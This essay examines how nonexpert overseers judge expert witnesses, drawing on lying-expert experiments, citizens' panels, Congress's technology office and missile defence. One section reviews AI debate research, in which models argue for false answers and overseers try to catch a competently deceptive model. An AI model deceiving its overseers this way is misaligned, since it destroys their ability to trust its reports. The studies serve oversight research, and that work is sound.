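Their subjects answered maths problems from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. Each problem had two possible answers, "a" and "b", and a 60-second limit. Subjects gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for a blank. Some worked alone. Others first heard from two "experts", who were fellow subjects picked at random and shown the correct answer. Each expert announced "a" or "b", and either could lie.

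One expert gained 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every listener who answered wrongly. The other expert had the opposite incentive. Listeners knew the experts were adversaries but did not know which one gained from their correct answers.

This makes disagreement between the experts mostly uninformative. If one says "a" and the other says "b", only listeners who can do the maths can tell which expert is lying, and they have little need of help. Agreement is more useful, because the friendly expert has no reason to lie. In an earlier article on the same experiments, Boudreau and McCubbins found that listeners did improve when both experts told the truth. A committee could use this by asking a company and its critics to list the facts they both accept.

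The researchers then tried to discourage lying. In some rounds, both experts knew they would pay a fixed penalty for a false statement. In others, the experimenter checked statements before reading them out and replaced false ones with the truth without saying so. The experimenter checked either every time or half the time, depending on the roll of a die.

A hostile expert facing 11 listeners loses $5.50 if they all answer correctly and gains $5.50 if they all answer wrongly. The expert is therefore $1 better off for each listener whom a lie moves from the right answer to the wrong one.

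- With no penalty, a lie pays if it fools even one listener.
- With a $1 penalty, it has to fool at least two.
- With a $5 penalty, it has to fool at least six.
- With a $15 penalty it can never pay, because there are only 11 listeners to fool.

The table gives estimated earnings per problem, in cents, for some of the conditions. "Lower scorers" had SAT maths scores below the group's median, and "difficult" problems were those that fewer than half of the people working alone got right.

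| Condition | Lower scorers | Higher scorers | Easy problems | Difficult problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working alone | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two experts, no penalty or checks | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Two experts who exchange reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| $1 penalty for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| $15 penalty for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| Experimenter checks half the time | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
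| Experimenter checks every time | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |

(One estimate is above the 50-cent maximum because the figures come from a statistical model.)

Competing experts alone did not help the lower scorers, who earned 7 cents with them and 9 cents without. When a $15 penalty was added, they earned 35 cents, almost as much as the higher scorers. If nobody had left a problem blank, earning 7 cents would mean getting about 57% of answers right, and earning 35 cents would mean getting about 85% right.

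The $1 penalty worked much better than Boudreau and McCubbins had predicted. A lie that fooled two people would still have been profitable, yet the lower scorers earned 28 cents. People may dislike paying a penalty for lying more than its cash value would explain. It isn't safe to assume that a company with far more at stake and a legal department to calculate the risk would show the same restraint.

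Experts who exchanged reasons also helped, but only on easy problems. On hard problems, listeners earned 12 cents with reasons and 13 cents without. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that those exchanges were either too hard to follow or turned into accusations of lying. This seriously limits what an overseer can gain from hearing two specialists argue, since overseers need help most on hard questions.

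Listeners did worse when checks happened half the time. They lost an average of 9 cents on difficult problems, a worse result than working alone, possibly because the checks led them to trust the experts while the hostile expert kept lying, since there was no penalty for getting caught. Results were uneven across conditions, so any single figure is weak evidence. With a $1 penalty for a lie caught by a check, listeners earned 43 cents on difficult problems, but with a $2 penalty they earned only 14 cents.

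Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that lay juries may be less of a problem than critics fear. Their experiment supports penalties and checks, but its "unsophisticated" subjects included people who had scored better than 87% of test-takers nationally. In the main penalty and checking conditions, experts could say only "a" or "b", so they had to either lie or tell the truth. A developer can instead change the subject or give a true but incomplete answer, and a penalty for false statements deters neither.

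### When the experts are AI models

AI researchers also have reason to study how laypeople judge experts, because they need people to supervise models that know more than those people do. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable models argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. They hoped that false claims would be easier to refute than to defend.

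Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe mixed early results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues got similar results with AI debaters in 2024. That year, Kenton and colleagues also tried debates without a hidden text, using weaker AI models as judges, but these did not consistently work better than letting the judge answer directly.

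Those experiments often had the single adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used a setup closer to ordinary life, in which an AI model gave its own answer and was right 75% of the time. Participants knew it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants questioned a chatbot before giving their final answer. Half of them read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning the chatbot.

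People were right 55% of the time before talking to the chatbot and 71% afterwards. They would have done slightly better by always accepting the chatbot's original answer. The group that had read both sides was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other group, but the overall difference was not significant.

However, people who had read both sides were more accurate on the questions that the chatbot had originally got wrong. This result matters more to an overseer, who needs to catch those answers. The researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. It is also unclear how far the improvement reflects sensitivity. People who had read both sides moved less towards the chatbot's answer, multiplying its odds by about 3 instead of 5, and there was no clear sign that this extra caution was greater when the chatbot was wrong. That looks like general scepticism,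 but general scepticism would normally also reduce accuracy when the chatbot was right, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss.

The chatbot was originally wrong on 192 questions, and the two groups together got 72 of them right. If rejecting the chatbot's answer counts as doubting it, the hit rate was about 38% and the false-alarm rate about 18%, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.6. This overstates people's ability to detect wrong answers a little, because in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people either caught it contradicting itself or pieced together the answer by questioning it in different ways. Cross-examination by a layperson can evidently work on a witness whose story is inconsistent. The researchers doubt that it would work on a model that deceived competently, and it should also fail on a company witness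 who has rehearsed.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They read an AI model's written answer, then spent about 20 minutes per question checking it online. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. People were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, so the list did not help. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would be useful to a layperson. Ten other people who used the web without any AI help were also right 73% of the time.

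The freelancers also became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong and even when they stood to earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who confirms a few true details in a wrong answer may trust its conclusion more. A legislator who checks a developer's risk report could easily do the same.

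The 2026 results are somewhat better for debate. Carro and colleagues asked people about little-known scientific developments, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. In that debate, one AI model's argument included the fact that the Concorde had carried passengers. The other model's argument was that supersonic flight had never worked, so it could not have been banned.

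Ninety-two people read a debate and then answered a question on the same subject. Of these, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser instructed to defend either the true answer or the false one. In that group, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet the group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

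The second group was in much the same position as a councillor questioning a company witness with nobody there to disagree. They could ask whatever they liked, and they became more confident but no more accurate.

The debate group still wasn't very accurate. Its share of right answers rose from 41% to 58%, but 53 right out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. Many people had started with a false belief, so there were plenty of errors to correct. People's confidence after the debate was some guide to whether they were right. Among everyone who read a debate on the subject they were asked about, excluding those who later talked with AI models, 61% were right. Of those among them who were at least 85% sure, 75% were right.

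When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate answers into three-person majority votes, 63% of the votes were correct after the debate, up from 43% before it. Discussing the debate with others made people more confident but no more accurate. It might therefore help for committee members to write down their views of a witness's answer before they discuss it.

Presentation can also sway people who judge debates. In the detective-story debates that Liu and colleagues ran with 369 people, tricks such as extra length, jargon or logical fallacies moved judgments towards the side that used them by about 9 percentage points. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used the trick, but those who did were less likely to choose that side (48%, compared with 63% of the others). People whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with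 46% for others. This may only be because careful people look at evidence, but it is still a reason for an overseer to write down what evidence each side has offered before judging who argued better.

Participants also did better when the truthful side spoke first, with 63% right compared with 41%. But each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so the truthful side may just have had an easier case in the two stories where it went first. This result is therefore not a good reason for a committee to change the order of its witnesses.

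### What carries over to a company witness

The listeners in these experiments had to judge answers they could not work out themselves, which is their most important similarity to nonexpert overseers. Their growing trust in a lone adviser and their tendency to be swayed by long answers and jargon probably apply to overseers of AI developers too, since neither seems to depend on the adviser being a machine.

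The opponents in the debate experiments are less comparable to those in a hearing. The AI debaters were equally capable and had the same evidence, but a critic of an AI developer may never have used the model in question, while the company has every test result. Each debater also had to defend a definite answer, and one of the two answers was correct. A company witness can instead say that the matter is complicated or promise to answer later in writing. Human witnesses also risk their careers and possibly prosecution if they lie, while a model instructed to argue for a falsehood faces no such penalty. This should make hearings more honest than the experiments, provided lies are likely to be discovered.

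### When an opponent helps

An opposing expert is most useful with access to the evidence. If a company has never published a test result, an outside critic can only say that the company might be hiding something, and the critic could say the same of a company that was hiding nothing. A former employee may know whether it is, but the most reliable remedy is to let a qualified critic see the logs and run the model before the hearing. In early experiments, debate seemed to work best when the debaters had read something the judge had not, as a critic with access would have.

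The opponent should also attack the specific answer and explain why the flaw matters. "These companies always play down the risks" applies equally to good and bad answers, so it can only spread general scepticism. Even a specific criticism may fail if it depends on an unfamiliar idea, as the admission about nonblind testing did. A comparison that anyone can follow would probably work better. Suppose a developer reports that 10% of novices completed a cyberattack with its model's help, and calls that low. The opponent could correctly object that the study lacks a control group, but would be much harder to ignore if they could show that no novices succeeded without the model. They would have to run the comparison first, which again requires access.

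Finally, a false answer has to cost the developer more, on average, than it gains. Suppose a false answer is worth $20 million to a developer because it delays a new rule, and the developer keeps that money even if the truth comes out. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the fine has to exceed $200 million to make lying unprofitable on average. If an outside reviewer with access raises the chance to 50%, a fine of just over $40 million is enough. Inspections without a fine would do little to deter false answers, and overseers who knew about the inspections might trust the developer's answers more than they should.

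## What citizens' panels do with expert witnesses

Members of a citizens' panel usually meet for several days, question the experts themselves, and sometimes choose which experts to hear. A neutral facilitator runs the discussion, and at the end the panel writes a report that usually gives its reasons. A trial jury, by contrast, hears the witnesses the lawyers choose, can't question them in many courts, and normally gives a verdict without explaining it.

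In other ways a panel is worse off. No judge keeps out weak evidence, no lawyer has spent months looking for flaws in a witness's testimony, and witnesses don't normally testify under oath. The members have to cross-examine witnesses themselves, much as city councillors do.

### How a panel questions an expert

*Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) examines three juries on onshore wind farms in Scotland, which followed a fairly typical procedure. The juries, with 47 members in total, met in Coldstream, Helensburgh and Aberfeldy in late 2013 and early 2014. Each jury met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart, and had to propose principles for deciding about wind farms.

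1. A witness gave a talk of 10 to 15 minutes. In two of the three sessions, a supporter and an opponent of wind power each spoke.
2. Jurors went into small groups to write questions and decide which mattered most.
3. They put those questions to the witnesses for about 20 minutes.
4. Witnesses answered leftover questions by email before the second Saturday, and the organisers gave jurors a handbook of published material.
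5. On the second Saturday the jurors discussed the evidence without the witnesses, drafted their principles and voted. Two organisers stayed to look things up for them.

Twenty minutes among 15 or so jurors is about 80 seconds each, so there was little time for questioning. Ranking the questions also has a drawback, because a juror who has noticed a flaw must persuade the group that it deserves one of the few slots. The gap between the Saturdays is more useful, because it lets jurors notice that a witness avoided a question and ask it again, which a council with one day of hearings can't easily do.

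### What the Oregon panels accepted and what they set aside

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review brings together 24 people, chosen at random to resemble the state's population, to spend five days on a single ballot measure. They question campaigners from both sides and background experts, then write a one-page statement for the voters' guide that the state mails to every registered voter's household. In *Judging Technical Claims in Democratic Deliberation*, Rountree (2021) studied the recordings and transcripts of two 2012 panels, one on a measure to allow private casinos and the other on a measure to end a corporate tax refund, known as the kicker, and give the money to schools. Rountree identified the five most disputed factual questions in each panel and traced how members handled them.

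Both panels began with a 45-minute exercise about an invented dispute over tearing down a historic courthouse. Members listed the marks of strong and reliable information, including neutrality, relevance, clarity and recent data. As the week went on, they used most of these criteria less and increasingly asked whether a claim was verifiable, meaning that somebody could check it, whether or not anybody had.

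Checking witnesses' claims worked best when a document could settle the matter. Opponents of the casino measure said that Oregon had agreements with Native American tribes that ruled out private casinos. "I want to see it in writing," one member said. A state official eventually supplied a sample agreement. It provided only that the tribes could stop running a community benefit fund if Oregon changed its constitution to allow casinos. The panel concluded, over the objections of the tribes' advocates, that the state had not promised to keep private casinos out. The members reached this conclusion by comparing the claim with its source, which took patience but no expertise in gambling law.

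The same standard could also lead members to accept a claim too easily. When one member doubted that ending the refund would leave businesses unaffected, others defended the claim because it came from a named economics institute. One of them said that having a source meant "it's factual". Nobody in that exchange seems to have asked how the institute had reached its conclusion.

Members handled numbers more carefully. They trusted numbers they could trace to a rule or a contract and distrusted forecasts, one of which a member called a "scientific wild-assed guess". Their casino statement told voters that the state lottery received about 65 cents of each dollar from its own video terminals and would receive 25 cents of each dollar from private casinos. To replace the state's lost income, casinos would therefore need to take in about 2.6 times the revenue the terminals lost. The panel discussed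 a similar figure but left it out of the statement because it depended on the assumption that gamblers would move from the terminals to the casinos.

Bias mattered less to panelists than the opening lists suggested. The kicker panel agreed that a witness from the teachers' union was "very biased" but was still inclined to hear from her, partly because she knew about school reserve funds. When a former police chief testified that casinos would affect crime, members complained that she was biased and also that she had offered no supporting facts. It seems sensible to treat an AI developer's staff the same way, by hearing what they know despite their bias and expecting them to support their claims with facts.

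The panels had the most trouble with disputed claims they could neither confirm nor refute. Each side of the casino debate brought an economist, and the two gave conflicting projections. The panel told voters that economists disagreed. It also changed "would" to "could" in a sentence about private casinos reducing the tribes' gaming revenue.

One panel member asked an expert witness for research supporting the claim that more casinos would create more problem gamblers, and the witness knew of none. The member suggested leaving the claim out instead of calling it uncertain, but he didn't convince the others. His rule puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. Overseers who applied it to an AI developer would treat a safeguard as unproven until the company produced evidence that it works. The rule would be a poor way to judge warnings about a danger that nobody has studied yet.

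The verifiability standard would work better on some of the five kinds of inadequate answer than on others. A panel using it would challenge a developer who offers no evidence, and should catch one who misdescribes a document the panel can get. The standard is much weaker against a false claim with a respectable source, and it would not reveal a contractor's result that the company never mentions. It also treats sound and poor forecasts much alike, which matters because much of what overseers want to know about AI is a prediction. A panel that changes every "would" to "could" is showing general scepticism about predictions.

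Rountree worries that a single dissenting expert could exploit this, as in court. But he also points out that the research needed to resolve many of these disputes didn't exist, so the recordings show how the members judged claims but not how often they were right.

### How organisers can steer a panel

The Oregon members could ask for another witness or a document, while the Scottish jurors mostly had to work with what the organisers gave them. A board of stakeholders listed possible witnesses, and the organisers approached 25 people to get seven. One of the seven sat on the board, because the organisers could find nobody else. None was a woman, though the organisers had invited several women.

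Witnesses at the Scottish panels received expenses but no fee, as did those at the nine other environmental panels that Roberts and colleagues compared with them. People with a strong interest in the subject are the most likely to give up a Saturday without a fee. On a panel about AI, this would favour developers, who can send salaried staff, while independent researchers may have to attend in their own time.

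The organisers asked the witnesses for their slides in advance, and none sent any. Some witnesses then made claims they did not support. Three later said the organisers should have screened the evidence. Screening would have stopped some bad claims, but it would also have let the organisers remove true ones they disliked. Roberts and colleagues prefer to make the evidence public, for instance by live-streaming it, so outside experts can check it. For AI, this would also let a company's former employees hear what it had told the panel.

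Organisers can also leave out a whole side of a debate. At a 2007 summit in London on climate change, which the British government used to inform its policy, the government's speaker had 20 minutes and speakers from business, trade unions, a consumer body and academia had five minutes each. Nobody presented an opposing argument, so the 152 participants had to think of any objections themselves.

In Scotland the omissions were subtler. The introductory witness, who was supposed to be neutral, was the only one to speak without an opponent. Jurors found his talk helpful but questioned his neutrality. On the second Saturday, they argued in detail about the economics of wind farms, comparing the claimed savings with their own bills and asking who would profit. On health and wildlife, they mostly wished for clear, unbiased facts and tended to accept or reject expert claims wholesale. The evidence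 they had received may explain much of this difference. Opponents of wind farms had described harm to health and wildlife, supporters had offered little in reply, and the handbook contained nothing on wildlife.

Letting members choose the witnesses reduces the organisers' power, and Roberts and colleagues rank it best in principle. But members may not know at the start what they need to hear about, and they may pick witnesses who agree with them. A sensible compromise is for organisers to choose the witnesses for the first day and members to choose the rest.

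Nonexperts do challenge experts when given time and permission. The Scottish witnesses had a low opinion of their audience, and one said afterwards, "I don't think people exercise a huge amount of thought." But several were surprised by how demanding and adversarial the questioning was, and the researchers saw jurors concentrating on facts. It is harder to establish whether nonexperts challenge the right claims, because that requires a case in which someone later checked the evidence.

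### The South Australian nuclear waste jury

In May 2016, a royal commission in South Australia recommended that the state pursue a business storing and burying other countries' used nuclear fuel. The commission based its financial case on a report by the consultants Jacobs MCM. The government then put the idea to two citizens' juries. The first, of 50 people, picked out the issues for public consultation. The second had about 350 members, including the original 50, and met for five and a half days over three weekends in October and November.

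Jurors had an unusual amount of say in choosing their witnesses. The second jury chose from a list of 200 candidates and heard from 31. A group of stakeholders had suggested 160 of the candidates, and the jurors had added the other 40.

In its report, the jury gave what it called "a powerful NO response" and named economics as one of four deciding issues, alongside consent, trust and safety. InDaily's *Nuclear citizens' jury* (2016) reports that jurors had heard from economists, many of whom doubted the commission's modelling. "Many have no confidence in the economics of the project," the jury wrote, citing Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute, a think tank, and the economist Richard Blandy. Critics of the plan had argued that the business case exaggerated the returns and that the project could easily lose money overall.

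Five days after the verdict, a parliamentary committee received Nuclear Economics Consulting Group's *Review of Jacobs MCM Report Commercial Model* (2016), an expert review of the same modelling. The review questioned most of the assumptions on which the profits depended.

| Assumption in the business case | The reviewers' objection |
| --- | --- |
| Customers would pay A$1.75 million per tonne of used fuel, plus transport. | The estimates of what countries would pay were "overly general and optimistic". |
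| The project would win half of the available market. | The report barely explained why it chose 50% over 25% or 75%. The market included Germany, about a tenth of the total, which had a policy against exporting its waste. |
| A 25% allowance would cover delays and overruns. | The figure came from non-nuclear projects, and nuclear ones tend to overrun by more. |
| Customers would pay on delivery, from year 11, well before the state paid for the permanent repository. | If the money arrived only once the repositories opened, the project would lose money in the consultants' own model. |

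The reviewers put the project's cost at about A$1.05 million per tonne, not counting royalties to the state. At the expected price, the project would make about A$0.70 million per tonne, or roughly A$96 billion on 138,000 tonnes before discounting for time. At the consultants' low price of A$1 million per tonne, it would lose about A$7 billion.

A juror could have found the weakness in the price without knowing anything about nuclear waste. The consultants assumed that a country would pay about as much as it would cost to build its own repository, and their report listed seven estimates of that cost, from A$0.45 million per tonne in South Korea to A$2.43 million in Switzerland. The expected price, including transport, was about A$1.95 million per tonne, and only the Swiss estimate was that high. The project would break even at about A$1.25 million, and only two of the seven estimates reached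 that. The comparison is rough, since the estimates covered different things and a country might pay extra to avoid a political fight at home. But it shows that the profit depended on an assumption that the report's own figures did little to support. An overseer could ask a developer which single assumption, if wrong, would reverse its conclusion that a model is safe, and then check the evidence for that assumption.

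Nuclear Economics Consulting Group's review supported the jury's distrust of the forecast but not its conclusion that the state should stop. The group called the modelling an acceptable starting point and thought the project might be profitable under some conditions. It considered the 10% discount rate conservative, because a high rate shrinks the value of distant profits, and it noted that the business case left out the benefits of jobs and taxes. It wanted more analysis and thought it was too early to decide whether the business was viable. The jury could still reasonably have wanted to stop, because it had grounds besides money.

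The reviewers had an interest too, because consultants in nuclear economics stand to gain from further studies of nuclear projects. Their call for more analysis therefore deserves some suspicion, but their criticism of the profits deserves more weight because it went against that interest.

The jury seems to have been right not to trust the forecast, but one case can't show whether it could tell a weak business case from a sound one, since a jury that distrusted every business case would also have been right. Many jurors also doubted the wider process, which could have made them distrust a sound model. The jury's reasons relied on named economists, so it is hard to tell how far jurors found the flaws themselves and how far they correctly chose whom to believe. Choosing correctly depends on critics who have seen the evidence, and the South Australian critics could read the whole business case.

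### When a vote beats its members

People sometimes defend large panels on the grounds that groups judge better than individuals. A mathematical argument usually credited to the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet supports this, but only if the members are right more often than wrong. Suppose 11 people vote on whether an answer is sound, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that a majority is right is about 75%. If they are all guessing, the chance is 50%. If each is right only 40% of the time, it falls to about 25%, which is worse than letting one member decide alone.

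Independence matters just as much, and the design of panels undermines it, because all the members hear the same witnesses and read the same handbook. Suppose this shared briefing is sound two times in three and misleading otherwise, and members are right 80% of the time after a sound briefing and 20% of the time after a misleading one. Each member is still right 60% of the time on average, but most of their mistakes now occur in the same cases, when the briefing has misled the whole panel.

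| | One member | Majority of 11 | Majority of 351 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, each right 60% of the time | 60% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| Independent, each right 40% of the time | 40% | 25% | under 0.1% |
| Shared briefing, each right 60% of the time on average | 60% | 66% | 67% |

When all members hear the same briefing, adding 340 people makes the panel right only one percentage point more often. Improving the briefing would help far more. If it were sound nine times in ten, the panel of 11 would be right about 89% of the time. An organiser with a fixed budget should therefore probably pay for a second source of evidence before inviting more members. Splitting the panel into groups that hear different witnesses would also help, provided each group records its view before they all meet.

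A majority isn't always the right threshold for rejecting an answer. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues in which people questioned a chatbot, they rejected about 38% of its wrong answers and about 18% of its right ones. Eleven people with those rejection rates, judging independently and voting by majority, would reject only about 20% of the wrong answers, fewer than one person would alone, and under 1% of the right ones. If four doubters were enough to send an answer for checking, the panel would catch about 65% of the wrong answers and question about 12% of the right ones, which is better than one person on both counts.

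Real people would gain less than this, because they tend to be fooled by the same answers. Even so, a panel that seeks consensus, as many do, is likely to lose the doubts of the few members who noticed something wrong.

### Panels on AI, and what they measure

Organisers have also held citizens' panels on AI, but mostly to find out what people want from it. In 2023, Meta brought together more than 1,500 people in four countries to discuss how AI chatbots should behave, and researchers at Stanford University surveyed them before and after. That November, 11 members of the British public formed a People's Panel on AI, which followed the events around the UK government's AI safety summit and wrote recommendations. In early 2024, 60 randomly selected people in Belgium spent three weekends discussing the role AI should have in the European Union.

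These three early panels dealt mainly with values and priorities, which ordinary people are well placed to judge. Whether a developer has told the truth about a particular danger is a different question, and a panel could spend three weekends on values and priorities without ever testing the developer's answer. Funding also matters, because a developer that pays for a panel on its own products has a direct stake in the result and the same influence over the agenda and witnesses that worried observers of the environmental panels.

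Surveys taken before and after a panel show whether people changed their minds, and sometimes whether they learned facts. Other measures show even less about whether panelists can detect inadequate answers. In Scotland, 97% of the jurors said they would take part in such a process again, which shows that they found it worthwhile. In Oregon, according to research that Rountree cites, voters who read a panel's statement learned more than those who read the government's summary or the campaigns' paid arguments, which is a good reason to hold panels.

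Better-informed people are not necessarily better at spotting bad answers. If a developer gave a panel nine true facts about its safeguards but left out that a contractor had bypassed them, the members would score well on a quiz about the safeguards, and their opinions would probably become firmer and more consistent. They would also be more likely to trust the safeguards than before.

To measure detection, researchers would have to plant flaws in some of the answers, as others have done with mock juries, and run many short panels. Three panels, as in Scotland, would be far too few, because members influence one another as they deliberate, so each panel counts as little more than one observation. A cheaper design would give each panel a dozen answers, some flawed, and have members privately mark the ones they doubt before any discussion. If members marked the answers again afterwards, researchers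 could see whether the discussion had helped. The organisers would have to reveal the planted flaws at the end, and should not let such a panel advise on real policy.

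## Whether technical staff make legislators better questioners

Unlike a citizens' panel, a legislature can keep technical staff for decades. Some legislatures have a technology assessment office, a permanent body that provides technical analysis independent of government and industry. The US Congress created the first one, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972, largely because it distrusted the answers it was getting from the presidency. According to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, the Johnson administration had repeatedly misled Congress about the Vietnam War, and members no longer wanted to rely on its "massaged numbers". Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, judges that this wish for independent advice did more to create the office than the worries about environmental harm from technology that had inspired the original idea.

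Brewer objected that a nonexpert with an adviser must still decide whether to believe the adviser. OTA's studies of missile defence are a hard test of that objection because the Defense Department had its own experts, who told Congress that OTA was wrong.

### From a committee's request to a briefing

An OTA study usually began when a committee chairman asked for one. The office also required the consent of the committee's senior member from the other party. The request then went to a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party. Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, a critical account written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, lists 15 stages in all. After the board approved a study, the main ones were these:

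1. A small team planned the study and recruited an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, labour and consumers.
2. The team and its outside contractors gathered the evidence, sometimes holding a workshop on one difficult question.
3. The panel met about three times to criticise the work.
4. As many as 100 outsiders reviewed the draft, including government agencies and companies with a stake in the subject.
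5. The director sent the board the final draft, with a memo on the reviewers' major criticisms and OTA's responses to them.
6. Once the board had approved the report, OTA published it. Staff also briefed members and testified at hearings.

The memo gave the board something that Goldman's novice would want, a record of how the experts had answered their critics.

A full report from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment took one to two years, cost about $500,000 and ran to 200 or 300 pages. Few members had time to read that much, so the office also gave them one-page summaries, and one senator asked whether those could fit on an index card.

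### Three designs

Britain set up its own office in 1989, and Germany followed in 1990. Each office's current head describes it, Bennett (2026) in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* and Grunwald (2026) in *Science Advice to Parliaments*. Both have an interest in making their offices look useful, but the basic arrangements are not in dispute. The American staff and budget figures come from Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*.

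| | United States (OTA, 1972 to 1995) | United Kingdom (POST) | Germany (TAB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | About 140 | 13 permanent staff, plus about 30 doctoral students a year for three months each | Employed by an outside research institute, currently one in Karlsruhe |
| Money | $22 million a year at its peak | Part of the House of Commons research service | A Bundestag budget, under a contract that goes out to tender every five years |
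| Who sets the agenda | Committee chairs, the board or the director asked for studies, and the board approved them | Staff draw up a shortlist from suggestions, and a board of members and outside experts advises | Committees and party groups make proposals, and the research committee chooses by consensus |
| Published work | Long reports with policy options | About 30 major briefings a year, each up to 3,600 words plus a summary | About 12 projects every 18 months, usually with policy options |
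| Direct help to members | Briefings, testimony and comments on draft laws | Confidential answers about its publications, and introductions to experts | Presentations to committees and party working groups |

The German consensus rule protects the opposition, because the governing parties normally have a majority on the committees and could otherwise vote down any study likely to embarrass the government.

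The British office gives up depth for speed. A doctoral student usually has 13 weeks to research and write a briefing, and conducts at most 15 interviews. That is probably enough to tell a member what the experts disagree about, but it is not enough to find out whether a company ran its safety tests properly.

### What the government claimed about missile defence

On 23 March 1983, President Reagan announced a research programme with the "ultimate goal of eliminating the threat posed by strategic nuclear missiles". It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which most people called Star Wars.

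The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) hired Ashton Carter, a physicist and former employee, to study whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could defend against ballistic missiles. Carter had access to classified government studies. Two senators asked for the paper in time for Foreign Relations Committee hearings, and one of them released it the day before a hearing in April 1984. OTA's director, John Gibbons, then read long passages from it to the committee.

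In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation". The weapons had to hit Soviet missiles while the missiles' engines were still burning. A missile like the American MX burns for three minutes and reaches an altitude of about 200 kilometres in that time. But studies for the Defense Department had found that a similar-sized missile with a 25% smaller payload could finish burning in under a minute, at 80 to 90 kilometres. That would leave very little time to hit it, and some beam weapons cannot reach that far down into the atmosphere. A senator who knew nothing about lasers could use this to ask what would happen if the Soviet Union built faster-burning missiles.

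Carter also pointed out that nobody had said whether the programme was meant to provide a perfect defence or a partial one. Without a stated goal, Congress had no technical standard for judging the programme's progress.

The Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Some critics also accused Carter of revealing secrets. Gibbons asked the physicist Charles Townes, the retired Air Force general Glenn Kent and the former defence official William Perry to review the paper and the department's criticisms. All three advised against withdrawing the paper.

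Warner objects that none of the three was sympathetic to missile defence, and that Townes had publicly opposed the programme. Carter also thanks Kent in the acknowledgements for helping with the research, which is a further reason for doubt. The reviewers may well have been right, but a senator who already suspected OTA of bias had no reason to be reassured by them.

OTA had also skipped its usual safeguards. The study was a background paper, so it had no advisory panel and did not need the board's approval. It cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 the director could spend without asking the board. Many people still took it for OTA's official view.

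### The 1988 report on feasibility and software

OTA published a more cautious report in 1985, this time with the usual panel and reviewers. Congress then passed a law requiring another study, on whether missile defence was feasible, whether it could survive an attack, and whether anyone could write the necessary software. The 18 members of the advisory panel included executives from McDonnell Douglas and Hughes Aircraft as well as university scientists, and the chief scientist of the SDI office attended as an observer.

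By then the government was claiming less for missile defence than many people thought. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) records the programme's position that neither it nor Reagan had ever aimed at a leakproof shield. The first phase was meant to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed.

A newspaper clipping from the Reagan Library (2025) reports that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the programme's director, James Abrahamson, still said publicly that they had enough technical confidence in this smaller goal. The SDI office put the cost of an interim system at about $60 billion. But an analyst at Livermore, a government weapons laboratory, calculated that the defence would need 30,000 to 40,000 interceptors, and that many missiles would still get through if the Soviet Union used decoys.

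OTA concluded that a first-phase system might be ready between 1995 and 2000, under optimistic assumptions. It might destroy "anywhere from a few up to a modest fraction" of the attacking warheads.

The report also explained the programme's best answer to this criticism, a tactic called adaptive preferential defence. The defenders give up some targets and protect the ones that the fewest warheads are approaching. In OTA's example, 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets. Half the targets face one warhead each and the other half face three. The defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it picks warheads at random, about 312 targets survive. If it defends the lightly attacked targets first, it saves all 500 and has 500 interceptors left, enough to save 166 of the others. The tactic more than doubles the number of surviving targets, to 666.

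However, it depends on telling warheads from decoys. Suppose nine decoys accompany each warhead and the sensors cannot tell them apart. Saving even a lightly attacked target then takes ten interceptors, so only 100 targets survive. A legislator who had worked through this example with an analyst would know to ask the programme's director for evidence that the sensors could recognise decoys.

OTA argued that large software systems, such as the one that runs the long-distance telephone network, become dependable only after long use and many corrections. But a missile defence system would get its first full trial in a nuclear war. OTA saw a "significant probability" that the system would then suffer a "catastrophic failure", defined as a loss of at least 90% of its performance.

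The same finding includes the SDI office's reply that the software problems were manageable, that adequate testing would be possible, and that the United States had deployed earlier systems without testing them completely. One of its examples was AEGIS, which defends ships. According to the next finding, AEGIS differs significantly from a full missile defence system. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* also rejected the claim that nobody could design a working system.

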